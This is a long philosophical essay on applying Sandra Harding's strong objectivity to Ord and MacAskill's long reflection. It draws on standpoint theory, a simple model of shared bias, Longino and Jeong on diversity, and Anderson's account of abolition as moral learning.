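# Strong objectivity as a design principle for civilization-wide moral inquiry

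## Harding's proposal and the idea of a long reflection

Strong objectivity is a term from feminist philosophy of science for a research standard, proposed by Sandra Harding, that goes beyond neutrality. Researchers who follow it examine themselves and their shared assumptions as critically as they examine what they study, and they take their first questions from the lives of marginalized people, meaning people with little power or standing in their society. The long reflection is an idea from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and it belongs to the literature on humanity's long-term future. They suggest that once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it should take a long time to work out what it ought to want before doing anything irreversible. Combining the two ideas gives a method in which a civilization examining its values should start from the lives of the people it has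 marginalized.

Harding was writing about science. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, she asks why openly political research in biology and the social sciences had given less distorted results than research that aimed at neutrality (Harding, 1993). Her explanation is that the usual methods cannot reliably catch a bias that nearly every researcher shares. Her remedy is to "start thought from marginalized lives". She means this as a way of finding questions, whose answers may well lie elsewhere, often in what powerful people believe and do.

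### Standpoints

Histories of the idea usually begin with Hegel's account of the master and the slave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* retells it as a story in which the slave reaches self-consciousness by struggling against the master and by working on the world with their own hands. Later thinkers concluded that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and then György Lukács applied this to class, arguing that workers have a better starting point than owners for understanding capitalism. In the 1970s several feminists independently asked whether something similar was true of women and men. The sociologist Dorothy Smith pointed to the care of bodies and houses, which falls mostly to women. That work frees men in ruling groups for abstract thought, and, as Harding reports the argument, the better women do it, the less those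 men see it as work. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock built a Marxist theory on the same division of labor. Patricia Hill Collins, another sociologist, showed how stereotypes of Black domestic servants limited what anyone, including the women themselves, could know about those women's lives. Harding turned arguments of this kind into advice on method.

The tradition depends on a distinction between a social location and a standpoint. A social location is a person's position in a social structure, which affects what that person tends to notice and know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Terri Elliot in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a person in a wheelchair sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Both see it that way without effort. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how a location shapes knowledge. In Elliot's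 example, it might begin when wheelchair users compare notes, realize that the architects had all pictured a visitor who walks, and ask how that came about. Harding wrote in 1991 that anyone can have a perspective "simply by 'opening one's eyes'", whereas a standpoint is an achievement. People outside the group can help to reach a standpoint and can use the questions that come out of it.

Philosophers commonly split standpoint theory into three theses. The mildest is the situated knowledge thesis. Wylie's version, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), holds that social location systematically shapes and limits what people know, including what they take knowledge to be. The stairs example shows that some weak form of this is true. How much location matters for a given subject is a separate question, which Wylie leaves to investigation.

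According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint must be won through political or intellectual struggle. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) describe this struggle as collective, with members of a group together reflecting on and resisting the structures that oppress them. On this view, a lone individual with the right background does not yet have a standpoint.

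The controversial claim is the inversion thesis, which holds that people with less social power can know some things better because of their position. The usual argument for it concerns what people need to know to get by. Under colonization, Māori had to learn English, while settlers could manage without the Māori language, so Māori had some access to both worlds and settlers to only one. This argument about exposure and incentives is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect an advantage on every topic. Wylie accordingly says only that the oppressed "may" be better placed in some respects. She adds that no viable version of the thesis can treat a social group as having a fixed essence, or hold that oppressed people automatically know better.

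Fazelpour and Fleisher attach epistemic advantage to standpoints that a group has achieved, while Wylie thinks that a social location can sometimes confer an advantage too. If she is right, an inquiry has reason to listen to people who have never organized or developed a theory of their situation, as well as to movements.

Someone could accept all three theses and still start research wherever was convenient. Harding goes further and proposes that inquiry should begin from marginalized lives, because the most critical questions about accepted beliefs tend to come from there.

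### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord set out the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia. In his three-phase strategy, which the forum post *What is existential security?* quotes from the book, humanity first reaches existential security, then holds the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential.

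Existential security is a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Staying low is the more demanding condition. If the risk remained at 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it instead shrank by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks would never add up to more than 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little above 90%. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, according to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. By that estimate, existential security, the assumed starting condition, is a long way off.

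The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes a passage in which Ord says the reflection aims to settle for good what kind of future would be best for humanity. The answer might be the moral truth or, if truth does not apply to moral questions, whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If some disputes survive even that, the aim becomes the best available conciliation between the remaining views.

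Guesses at how long this would take, collected in the EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection*, range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" through tens of thousands of years to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million. Descriptions of who would take part are just as loose. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that many people might have other projects, and that there would be a public conversation they could join if they wished. MacAskill once pictured ten billion people working on the question for ten thousand years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he is more specific, proposing as much cultural and intellectual diversity as possible, limits on any one culture's power to conquer the rest, and fairly free migration, since people's moves are some evidence of which societies are better to live in. The forum writer Larks, whose critique *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022) includes those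 passages, worries that people sheltered from competition would get worse at reasoning. Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that holding off irreversible change for centuries would require something like a world government, and that the arrangement might never end.

MacAskill has since moved to a more general notion. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia, meaning a place one passes through, as a society at a halfway stage that is already "on track for a near-best future". Such a society can guide itself towards very good outcomes without having settled on a destination, even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill provisionally suggests some features: people keep many futures open, have the ability and motive to reflect on their values, and organize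 collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time.

A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a precise definition. A "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of one worth nothing would just qualify, so the definition allows considerable risk.

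In another footnote, MacAskill drops the assumption that reflection must be long. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, could do so much thinking that the process might take little calendar time. This complicates any attempt to bring in Harding. If the achievement thesis is right, standpoints develop as people organize and argue with one another over years, and faster computers would not obviously speed that up. A reflection lasting a few months could end before some of the standpoints it needed had formed.

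### AI-assisted value inquiry

AI-assisted value inquiry is the use of AI systems to collect, compare, criticize or develop moral views. It does not require superintelligence. Suppose a government wants to know what adult children owe to frail parents. A language model could interview fifty thousand people, sort their reasons into a few dozen positions, write the best objection it can find to each, and present that objection to the people who hold the position. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested a more ambitious use. He thought that during a long reflection, AI systems might do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, while humans would judge what is right and wrong, at least at first.

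This kind of work is also useful well before existential security is achieved. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that some ethical questions cannot wait for the long reflection, because they bear on which risks to reduce now. One is whether it is good in itself to bring more happy people into existence. Someone who thinks it is not may care much less about preventing a peaceful extinction than a permanent dystopia.

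### Why join the two ideas

If everyone who commissioned and built the system for the inquiry about frail parents assumes that care is a family's private business, the interviews will cover how much sons and daughters should do. They probably won't cover why daughters do most of the work or why nobody pays them for it. A home care worker might bring this up unprompted, but the model might file the remark as off topic. Conducting fifty thousand interviews would make the answers more precise but wouldn't improve the question.

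In the sciences, correction of this sort has come from outside. Harding's example is the women's movement, whose insights let researchers see sexist assumptions they had not caught with their own methods. Other people in the same society can notice what the members of a discipline miss, but an inquiry that includes a whole civilization has no outsiders to do this. If it ends in an irreversible step, later generations cannot correct the mistake either. Extra time may not help much, since Aristotle spent a good part of his life on ethics and still defended slavery, an example MacAskill himself uses. Enslaved people in Athens were well placed to question that view. The main reason to think Harding's standard might suit a long reflection is that a civilization does contain people outside the group in charge, and she advises going to them for the first questions.

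The diversity in MacAskill's version already partly serves this purpose, because societies that disagree can criticize each other's views. But if the leading people in every society share an assumption, their differences on other matters won't lead them to question it. Migration is also a limited check, because it reflects only the choices of people who can move.

It is unclear whether the advice would work, because Harding developed it for empirical research and moral questions may differ in ways that matter. Critics also object that inquirers must know who is marginalized before they can begin, and that a list of marginalized groups goes out of date when hierarchies shift.

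No published text appears to set out the combined proposal. The closest is probably Böhnert's *Whose future?* (2025), on long-term governance, the branch of policy that deals with problems such as nuclear waste. Böhnert asks who the "we" is in sentences about what we know and what we may lose, and borrows a question from Harding about people who share a conceptual framework: "how are these like-minded people supposed to reveal it?" The article concerns governance of the environment and technology and contains no procedure for a civilization's moral inquiry. Fazelpour and Fleisher use standpoint theory to argue for certain kinds of diversity in the design and evaluation of AI. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) applies strong objectivity to annotators, the people whose judgments developers use to align AI systems with human values. That paper presents Harding as treating objectivity as an obstruction,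 but in her 1993 essay she argues nearly the opposite, that the conventional idea of objectivity is too weak and research needs a stricter one.

The procedure is therefore a reconstruction. Harding contributes the instruction to start from marginalized lives and the demand that inquirers examine themselves. Ord and MacAskill contribute the setting, the long reflection. Someone still has to work out from these materials how to choose the groups, how to find out what people in them think, what to hand over to AI, and when to revise the choice. Harding, Ord and MacAskill should not be blamed if those steps fail.

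## What strong objectivity requires

Harding argues that when teams with different values repeat an experiment on the same phenomenon, a result influenced by one team's values will stand out from the others. If all the teams share a value, its influence goes unnoticed because it affects all their results. Harding concludes that scientific method has no procedure for even identifying such shared values, and that research challenges them only by luck.

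She admits in a note that this makes science look better than it is, because fraud and carelessness often get through too. Researchers also seldom attempt replications, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, and contradicted results persist in the literature. But those are failures to carry out the method, and Harding's complaint would still apply if everybody carried it out perfectly.

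The same thing can happen without politics. Munafò and Davey Smith (2018), in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, describe a common test in which cells make a fluorescent protein that researchers use to monitor the cells' activity. Some compounds that researchers add to change that activity are themselves fluorescent, so every laboratory that repeats the test with those compounds will be misled in the same way. Munafò and Davey Smith recommend triangulation, which means studying one question with several methods whose assumptions are unrelated. Harding's remedy is similar but uses social positions instead of laboratory methods. The parallel is imperfect because people in one society grow up with many of the same beliefs.

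### Shared bias in numbers

Suppose that some quantity has a true value and that N inquirers each estimate it. Every estimate is 5 units too high because of an assumption they all share. Each also contains a random error, independent of everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 10. The group reports the average. Its mean squared error (the squared distance from the truth, averaged over many repetitions) is the square of the shared bias plus the variance of the averaged random errors:

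5² + 10²/N = 25 + 100/N

That comes to 125 for one inquirer, 26 for 100 and 25.01 for 10,000, so the last 9,900 people improve the result by less than one unit. The group also has no way to tell that its answer is off by 5, because with 10,000 inquirers the answer would appear accurate to within about 0.2.

Now suppose that exactly half the inquirers lack the bias. The average is off by 2.5, and the mean squared error is 6.25 + 100/N, which is 7.25 for 100 inquirers and 6.26 for 10,000. This is much better, but most of the remaining error persists as the group grows. More usefully, the inquirers now disagree in a pattern. With 100 of them, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 5, and the standard error of that difference is only 2, so someone might notice the gap and ask why.

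However, they can't tell from the gap which half is right. If 100 inquirers use only the 50 estimates from the unbiased half, their mean squared error falls to 2, but if they choose the wrong half, it rises to 27. Averaging all 100 estimates gives 7.25, so choosing a half reduces their expected error only if their chance of choosing correctly is better than 79%. An inquiry that brings in dissenters but is bad at judging between arguments would be more accurate if it compromised.

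Dissenters are also usually a minority. If nine in ten inquirers share a bias of 5 and the tenth lacks it, the average is still off by 4.5, and the squared bias falls only from 25 to 20.25. Polling an entire civilization would hardly improve on polling its majority. The data would contain the gap of 5 between the two groups, but somebody would have to think of comparing them.

When inquirers differ over a value, they can test whether it affects their findings, as a recent dispute shows. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social programs. The organizers had first asked the 158 researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams tended to report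 more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones, because they chose different statistical models. That finding now looks weak, because Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl then tried 84 specifications, and in 81 of them the researchers' views made no statistically significant difference, as the newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports.

Still, the two sides could have this argument only because the researchers' opinions varied and someone had recorded them. Comparing the teams can't test anything they all took for granted. The reanalysis also makes an assumption about which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A reader's comment under the post points out that this isn't obvious, since some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programs.

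### Where the questions come from

The second step of Harding's argument concerns how researchers choose problems. Philosophers of science have traditionally distinguished the context of discovery, in which researchers pick problems, define concepts and think up hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they test the hypotheses. On the usual view, only testing has rules. Harding replies that this lets values enter through the statement of the problem and remain there, because testing the hypothesis does not examine them. She finds it implausible that a field's critics will spot the assumptions that support a social arrangement if everyone the field regards as competent to criticize its work benefits from that arrangement. She notes that by 1989 even the US National Academy of Sciences counted decisions about which problems to pursue among the methods of science.

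Harding's third step is to start from marginalized lives. One reason is that people at the top of a hierarchy can fail to see the work that keeps them there, as in Dorothy Smith's account of housework. Another is that people for whom an arrangement works badly have more cause to ask why it exists. Harding says women's lives are better places to start questioning a social order because women's conditions are, in many cases, worse than their brothers'.

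Primatology is a common example of how researchers can expose assumptions by asking new questions. As Bueter (2024) recounts in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, until the 1970s primatologists mostly watched males, and mainly their fights and dominance hierarchies. They described females as passive and coy. When more women and feminists entered the field, they asked about competition between females, cooperation between males, and males' dealings with infants, and their observations contradicted the earlier description.

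Observation methods changed too. Many field researchers had noted whatever they could see, which in practice meant whatever struck them as important. A second observer with the same idea of what mattered could have repeated such a study and confirmed it. In 1974 Altmann proposed choosing an animal or group in advance and recording specified actions for a set period.

Critics doubt that cases like this support feminists' conclusions. Susan Haack describes science as correcting itself through its ordinary standards and critical discussion, which might have removed the biases anyway. Cassandra Pinnick objects that no data support the empirical claim that marginalized standpoints have an advantage. Bueter answers that there are many case studies, and that several disciplines began to drop sexist frameworks at about the same time, during the second wave of the women's movement. The timing is decent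 evidence that the movement mattered. The case studies are less useful for judging how reliable the method is, because historians write up the questions that led somewhere, and nobody seems to have counted the ones that didn't. Primatology also fits the weaker claim that any newcomers with different assumptions might have done as well.

### Studying the inquirers

The last step is the self-examination that Harding calls strong reflexivity. She wants inquirers placed "on the same critical, causal plane" as the things they study. If a sociologist explains voters' beliefs by their upbringing, income and friends, then the sociologist's own beliefs need the same kind of explanation, including the ones that seem true. Harding thinks beliefs held throughout a culture act as unacknowledged evidence at every stage of research, including the decision about when to stop. She adds that the most critical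 study of a research community is possible only from the perspective of people it has marginalized. Strong reflexivity therefore depends on the third step, and insiders could not achieve it just by examining their own consciences.

Harding answers the objection that objectivity can still mean freedom from values, and that feminists have found a better method for reaching it. On that view, starting from marginalized lives is a technique for removing values from the results. One of her replies is that the technique involves sending researchers out to reorganize social life, which would be an odd way to get value-free results. Another is that no method will produce such results. Even after researchers have removed loyalty to masculinity and to femininity, their conclusions will still contain assumptions of their own time that later generations will notice.

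For someone designing a procedure, much of this dispute is about terminology. The last reply matters more, because if Harding is right, a long reflection could fully meet her standard and still be wrong in ways its members can't see. Meeting the standard would therefore not by itself justify an irreversible step.

Harding wants to keep some values in research. In Harding (1995), *Strong objectivity*, she calls neutrality an obstacle to objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a research project from the start. In her 1993 essay, she claims that values which advance democracy have "systematically generated less partial and distorted beliefs than others". By democracy she means real dialogue in a community, and she recommends John Dewey's principle that people who will bear the consequences of a decision should have a proportionate share in making it. Her claim about these values is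 plausible for the cases she has in mind, but she offers no systematic comparison.

### The limits Harding sets

Harding turns to marginalized people's lives only for questions. A home care worker may be the first to ask why her wages are so low, but the answer may be in a finance ministry's budget rules, which she has never seen. Many criticisms of standpoint theory are aimed at claims Harding rejects, including the claim that marginalized people have the answers.

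Harding holds that starting inquiry from marginalized lives is necessary for maximizing objectivity but not sufficient. An inquirer can start there and still reason badly or collect poor data. "Necessary" seems too strong in general, since chemists can discover that a compound is fluorescent without consulting marginalized people. The claim is more plausible for subjects in which a hierarchy affects what people notice, and Bueter likewise limits the advantage of a marginalized standpoint mostly to matters connected with social hierarchies.

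There is also no single ideal life to start from. Harding points out that liberal feminism began from the lives of educated women in Europe and the United States, and Marxist feminism from the lives of women who worked for wages. Each group's lives help explain some parts of the social order. These lives conflict with one another, and a single person can have divided commitments, as a feminist scientist may. Harding grants that thinking from several conflicting lives can seem impossible, but replies that conflict negotiators, domestic workers and mothers do it all the time.

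Members of dominant groups can do this work, as Hegel did without being a slave and Marx did without being a factory worker, and Harding thinks they must. If only women could produce feminist knowledge, men would have an excuse for leaving it to them. Beyond reading, she asks such people to listen, learn a group's history and hopes, examine how they themselves help to keep it down, and take personal risks for its causes. She also wants women to actively direct the agendas of the movements they belong to, so that other people's participation doesn't replace their control.

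Harding does not think that every view is as good as any other. People believe different things, but conflicting claims about the world, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is round", are not equally true. She suspects that relativism is often the most a dominant group can bear to concede to its critics. Telling critics that their claims are valid for them, and the group's claims for the group, does not answer their criticism.

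In her notes, she describes a less familiar limit, which is that the method needs some movement between the top and bottom of a society. Some marginalized people must be able to observe what people at the center do and get the center's attention, and some people at the center must know marginalized lives well. She doubts that a totalitarian system would produce standpoint theories. She also expects better theories of knowledge to eventually replace her own.

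### A checklist for a moral inquiry

The six requirements below are a reconstruction, because Harding never turned these points into a test for a moral inquiry. The signs come from applying the requirements to the imagined government inquiry into what adult children owe to frail parents, with home care workers as one of several starting groups.

| Requirement | Sign that the inquiry has met it | Sign that it has only imitated it |
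| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Take the first questions from marginalized lives | The agenda includes questions that the organizers had not drafted, and records show whose lives prompted them | The organizers write the questions, then recruit care workers to answer them |
| 2. Start from several groups whose lives conflict | The findings say where the groups disagree, as when care workers want higher pay and poor families need cheaper care | One spokesperson, or a composite "marginalized view", stands in for everyone |
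| 3. Look for answers wherever they lie | Investigators also study ministries, employers and well-off families | Every study is about care workers and their problems |
| 4. Hold every answer to the same standards | The inquiry has rejected claims from care workers and from officials, and given its reasons | Testimony ends the discussion, or each group's view counts as true for that group |
| 5. Study the inquirers | People from the starting groups have examined the sponsors, staff and methods, and the design has changed as a result | The staff publish a statement about their backgrounds and carry on as before |
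| 6. Share the work and the control | Care workers can add a line of inquiry over the organizers' objections, and other staff also learn to think from care workers' lives | A panel of care workers gives advice that nobody has to follow, or the staff leave "their" questions to the panel |

Most of the signs of success are changes that the organizers would not have made by themselves. These are harder to fake than a diverse list of participants, but an organizer who had read the table could still plant a few surprising questions and reject a token claim from each side. The signs are therefore evidence rather than proof, and a good inquiry might occasionally lack one. For instance, if the organizers drafted excellent questions, the care workers might have little to add.

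Requirement 5 could continue forever, because the people who examine the inquirers have assumptions of their own. Harding gives no stopping rule. A practical version might have each starting group examine the organizers, have the groups examine one another, and stop when a further round no longer changes the design. Shared biases could still remain, for the reason shown in the calculation.

Requirements 4 and 6 can also conflict. If a starting group controls the agenda, it can steer the inquiry away from evidence that embarrasses it. The table therefore includes a power for care workers to add lines of inquiry, but not one to remove them. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it gives care workers less than full control, and some standpoint theorists would probably want them to have more.

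### Longino's diverse critics

The philosopher Helen Longino arrives at several of these requirements without giving marginalized lives a special place. She starts from the fact that data alone don't determine which hypothesis they support. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behavior is evidence that the hormone causes the behavior only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not by-products of them. Social values can enter science through background assumptions like this one, and her remedy is criticism from people who don't share those assumptions.

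Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions for a community in which criticism works. It needs public forums for criticism. It must change its beliefs over time in response, rather than merely tolerate dissent. It needs public standards that critics can both appeal to and criticize. Its members also need equality of intellectual authority, so that no consensus rests on political or economic power or on the exclusion of dissenters. She later called this equality "tempered", and it never meant that everyone has equal authority on every matter regardless of training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can also lose equal standing by failing to respond to criticism.

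Longino acknowledges the problem of shared bias in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. She says that assumptions held by every member of a community escape criticism and may even gain strength, because they seem to have survived a good critical process. She would look for critics in other communities, but concedes that these may be too distant in space or time. When such critics do appear, the community has to abandon the assumption only if it conflicts with data, values or goals that the community accepts. Otherwise, it just has to hold the assumption with less confidence. This demand is modest, but people may need to be less confident before they make an irreversible choice.

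In *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, the sociologist Tay Jeong (2024) compares the two approaches as rival causal accounts. Jeong finds two mechanisms in the case for diversity. Members of a varied group have different biases, so no single bias can produce a false consensus, and the group can draw on a wider range of evidence and background assumptions. Neither mechanism requires anyone to be a better inquirer than anyone else. The rival account is the inversion thesis, which Jeong calls the thesis of epistemic advantage. Jeong reads it as the causal claim that marginality improves people's capacity to inquire once they have achieved a standpoint. Jeong sets aside the obvious harm that poverty and poor schooling do to that capacity.

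The earlier model shows why the difference matters. Suppose that half of 100 inquirers err by +5 and the other half by −5. Their biases cancel, so the mean squared error of the average is 1, and siding with either half would raise it to 27. In this pure case of dispersed biases, the inquiry should keep everyone in. In the pure case of advantage, one half has no bias, and siding with it gives the best result. Longino and Harding both rely on argument rather than averages, but the practical question remains whether newcomers are there to balance the others or to correct them.

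Jeong separates a strong version of the advantage thesis from a weak one. On the strong version, marginalized people are better inquirers across a whole subject, such as the study of poverty, than others with the same money and training. Its supporters often rely on the argument from exposure, on which Māori knew two worlds and settlers only one. Jeong reports the philosopher Uma Narayan's worry that colonized people who have to learn a second language rarely master both. On the weak version, marginality helps people see or do some particular things, such as notice distortions that power has produced. Jeong argues that this is true of many backgrounds and is not a separate theory. Supporters of diversity can use it to identify what marginalized people are likely to contribute.

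Harding compares lives as sources of questions, and anyone can pursue a question once someone has asked it. Her advice therefore does not depend on the strong version. The weak version is enough if marginalized lives often prompt questions that everyone else has missed.

Longino's theory supports requirement 4 most firmly, through its public standards. It also supports requirement 2, because Longino wants inquiry to include many points of view, and the part of requirement 6 that keeps power from deciding the outcome. It partly supports requirement 5, because critics must examine background assumptions, but inquirers don't have to explain their own beliefs as they would explain other people's. Longino objects that standpoint theory requires people to know who is marginalized before they can start from those people's lives. Her own theory avoids this problem because it is open to critics from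 everywhere.

The strong advantage thesis supports requirement 1 and would give starting groups considerable control, but it offers no reason to have several such groups. Jeong observes that standpoint theorists who praise variety among oppressed groups are relying on the case for diversity, unless they are willing to rank the groups by how oppressed they are. The thesis also gives members of dominant groups little to do, although Harding insists that they take part. Requirement 3 comes from Harding, and neither of Jeong's two theories provides it.

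For a long reflection, the choice between the theories matters most for requirement 1. Jeong notes that the case for diversity supports adding members of a group only while the group is underrepresented. If every group took part in proportion to its share of humanity, none would be underrepresented, and this argument would give no reason to begin with anyone in particular. Longino could still object if some participants had no real authority. To justify starting with questions from marginalized people even when everyone is present and has a fair hearing, one needs at least the weak advantage thesis and some evidence that it holds for moral questions.

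## Whether a method for science works for moral questions

Harding took her examples mainly from biology and the social sciences, where researchers can often investigate a new question by observation. Primatologists who wondered whether females compete could watch them. Researchers asking what adult children owe to frail parents can measure how many hours daughters spend on care, but they can't determine by measurement how much care is owed. The method's success in primatology therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work in ethics.

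The method might improve moral beliefs in three ways, listed here from the strongest case to the weakest. It might reveal neglected facts about how people live, reveal objections that nobody in charge had heard, or improve moral judgment itself.

Moral views usually depend on some facts. A minister who thinks that care is a family's private business may believe that most families cope, while home care workers see the ones that don't. Finding out whether the minister is wrong about that is ordinary social science, and Harding's argument applies to it unchanged. But correcting the belief will improve the minister's moral view only if the view really depended on it, and people are good at finding other reasons for what they already think.

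An objection can be new even when the facts are familiar. Everybody in the ministry may know that daughters do most of the caring, but it may still take a daughter to object that people praise her devotion to avoid paying her. Once she raises the objection, a civil servant can weigh it as well as she can, so the weak advantage thesis is enough here, and nobody has to assume that she is the better moral judge. People burdened by an arrangement will raise bad objections too, and inquirers will have to sort the good from the bad by ordinary argument.

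The claim that people who have achieved a marginalized standpoint have better moral judgment goes much further. It means they would weigh the considerations more accurately than others who had the same facts and had heard the same objections. Testing this would require finding disputes in which both sides were equally well informed, and knowing independently which side was right. The nearest substitute is to check who was right about cases that now seem settled, such as slavery, but it is debatable whether that is a fair test of anyone's reliability.

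### Anderson's history of abolition

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied the abolition of slavery as an example of how societies learn about morality. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how anyone can tell that a change in norms was progress without assuming that today's norms are correct. She proposes looking at how the change came about. If people learned something, by reducing their biases or by trying out another way of living, there is reason to believe that the outcome was an improvement. Some difficulty remains, because someone still has to decide which influences were biases. But most people would recognize the bias she has in mind in other contexts. A conclusion deserves less trust when it serves the interests of the person who reached it and nobody is in a position to challenge that person.

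Elizabeth Anderson argues that slaveholding societies failed to see that slavery was wrong mainly because slaveholders had power and answered to nobody for it. Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* traces this idea to John Dewey's psychology, which holds that people who can enforce their demands find it extraordinarily hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. They distort the facts or reinterpret the principle so that it no longer applies to them, often without noticing. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes "endless volumes" in which slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were happier than poor workers in the North, because an owner would not throw them out when the price of cotton fell.

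Opponents of slavery could have the same bias. The French philosopher Condorcet accepted that slavery violated human rights, but proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most people then being born into slavery enslaved for decades. According to Tam, he imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that masters who had robbed, raped and murdered could teach enslaved people to use freedom responsibly before emancipation. Anderson compares this with his writing on women, whose equal rights he wanted society to recognize immediately because he thought any delay would continue the violation.

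This is a neat test because the same philosopher applies the same principle in both cases. It isn't conclusive, since Condorcet didn't expect women to riot, and a different forecast could justify a different policy. Anderson would presumably answer that the forecast itself was biased, because Condorcet was isolated from the people he was making predictions about. If so, he needed better facts about them more than better principles.

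Abolitionists often appealed to general principles, such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all humans before God. Anderson argues in her 2015 address *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* that these principles settled nothing, because the two sides disagreed about what they implied. A slaveholder could agree that he should treat his slaves as he would want a master to treat him, and conclude that he should be a kind master. Asking him to imagine trading places did little good, because he would supply the imagined slave's feelings himself. Making people's beliefs more consistent did not reliably help either. White abolitionists and defenders of slavery shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises, and a person could build a fairly consistent defense of slavery from them.

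Anderson distrusts philosophers' thought experiments too. People often regret real decisions even when they had all the information and deliberated carefully. She thinks imagined deliberation about a choice nobody faces should count for even less. One of her examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about people who grow from seeds that drift in through the window and take root in the carpet. If humans reproduced like that, Anderson says, society would be so different that nobody knows what moral rules would make sense in it.

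#### What resistance changed

According to Anderson, enslaved people's own actions were far better evidence than any of these arguments. Against the claim that they were better off than free workers, she points out that enslaved people continually escaped north, while free workers did not stream south asking to be enslaved. This refuted the slaveholders about as well as a survey could have, without relying on testimony they would have dismissed. Enslaved people also rejected the rules, in Anderson's view, by breaking tools, walking off plantations without a pass, and killing and roasting their owners' pigs.

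Anderson uses the word "contention" for organized practices in which people complain about the rules, demand changes and disrupt ordinary life until others have to respond. Tam reports one of her examples, from the French Caribbean and the American South, where the authorities responded to unrest by granting enslaved people some rights, such as not having to work on Saturday afternoons. Anderson compares contention to the double-blind trial in medicine. Neither guarantees a true result, but people should have more confidence in conclusions they reach with such techniques than in those they reach without them.

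The comparison between blinded trials and contention is loose. A blinded trial keeps researchers from knowing things that would bias them, whereas contention makes somebody harder to ignore, and people may give in to pressure without changing their minds. In Anderson's own account of the American civil rights movement, some Northern businesses pressed their Southern branches to desegregate partly because segregation was making them look bad. Those businesses changed their policy, but not necessarily their moral beliefs.

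Her clearest example of an unheard objection comes from inside the antislavery movement. White abolitionists tended to describe the wrong of slavery as cruelty and deprivation, and concluded that they owed enslaved people sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists objected that the goal should be recognition of their dignity, with full political and legal rights. More facts about cruelty would not have produced this objection, since both groups already knew about the cruelty. But once Black abolitionists had raised it, white abolitionists could understand and accept it.

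#### What emancipation changed

Anderson treats the end of slavery as a set of "experiments in living", in which people test moral principles by living under them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines the systems of free labor that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery. White observers saw that food production had fallen and that freed people refused to work long hours, and concluded that freed people were unfit for freedom. Anderson starts from the freed people's situation and reads the same facts differently. They were recovering from injuries and exhaustion, spending time with their families, and growing food for themselves where they had once grown sugar. The observers admired people who worked for themselves, but didn't notice that freed people were trying to do the same.

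This is close to what Harding recommends. The observers asked why freed people wouldn't work, but from the freed people's side the better question was what they wanted free labor to be. Anderson concludes that in all these societies freed people's participation led to freer labor systems than many white abolitionists would have set up based on their own moral arguments.

If she is right, a long reflection that consisted only of discussion would lack one of its main sources of evidence. The reflection would also need to let people try different arrangements reversibly and on a small scale, and the people living under each arrangement would have to help judge how it went.

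### How much one history can prove

Anderson concludes from these cases, in a passage that Tam quotes, that mass resistance "is needed to activate genuine practical reasoning across all levels of society". A few related histories are weak evidence for a claim about what is needed. Suppose we start with even odds between a strict hypothesis, that every case of moral progress involves resistance by the people affected, and a looser one, that 70% of cases do. One case with resistance raises the probability of the strict hypothesis only to 59%. Five independent cases would raise it to 86%, but abolitionists in different countries influenced one another, so Anderson's cases support it less than independent ones would. A single clear case without resistance would refute the strict hypothesis, and laws against cruelty to animals or the neglect of infants look like such cases.

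The historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives another reason for caution. As 80,000 Hours summarizes his view, enslaved people attacked slavery periodically in many civilizations, but a lasting moral campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. (The Haitian Revolution ended slavery by force, but it began after the British campaign had started.) If resistance was common and successful campaigns were rare, resistance can't have been enough by itself. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes much of the timing to circumstances that the American Revolution created. Harding's remark that some marginalized people must be able to get the attention of people at the center fits this history better than a law about resistance does.

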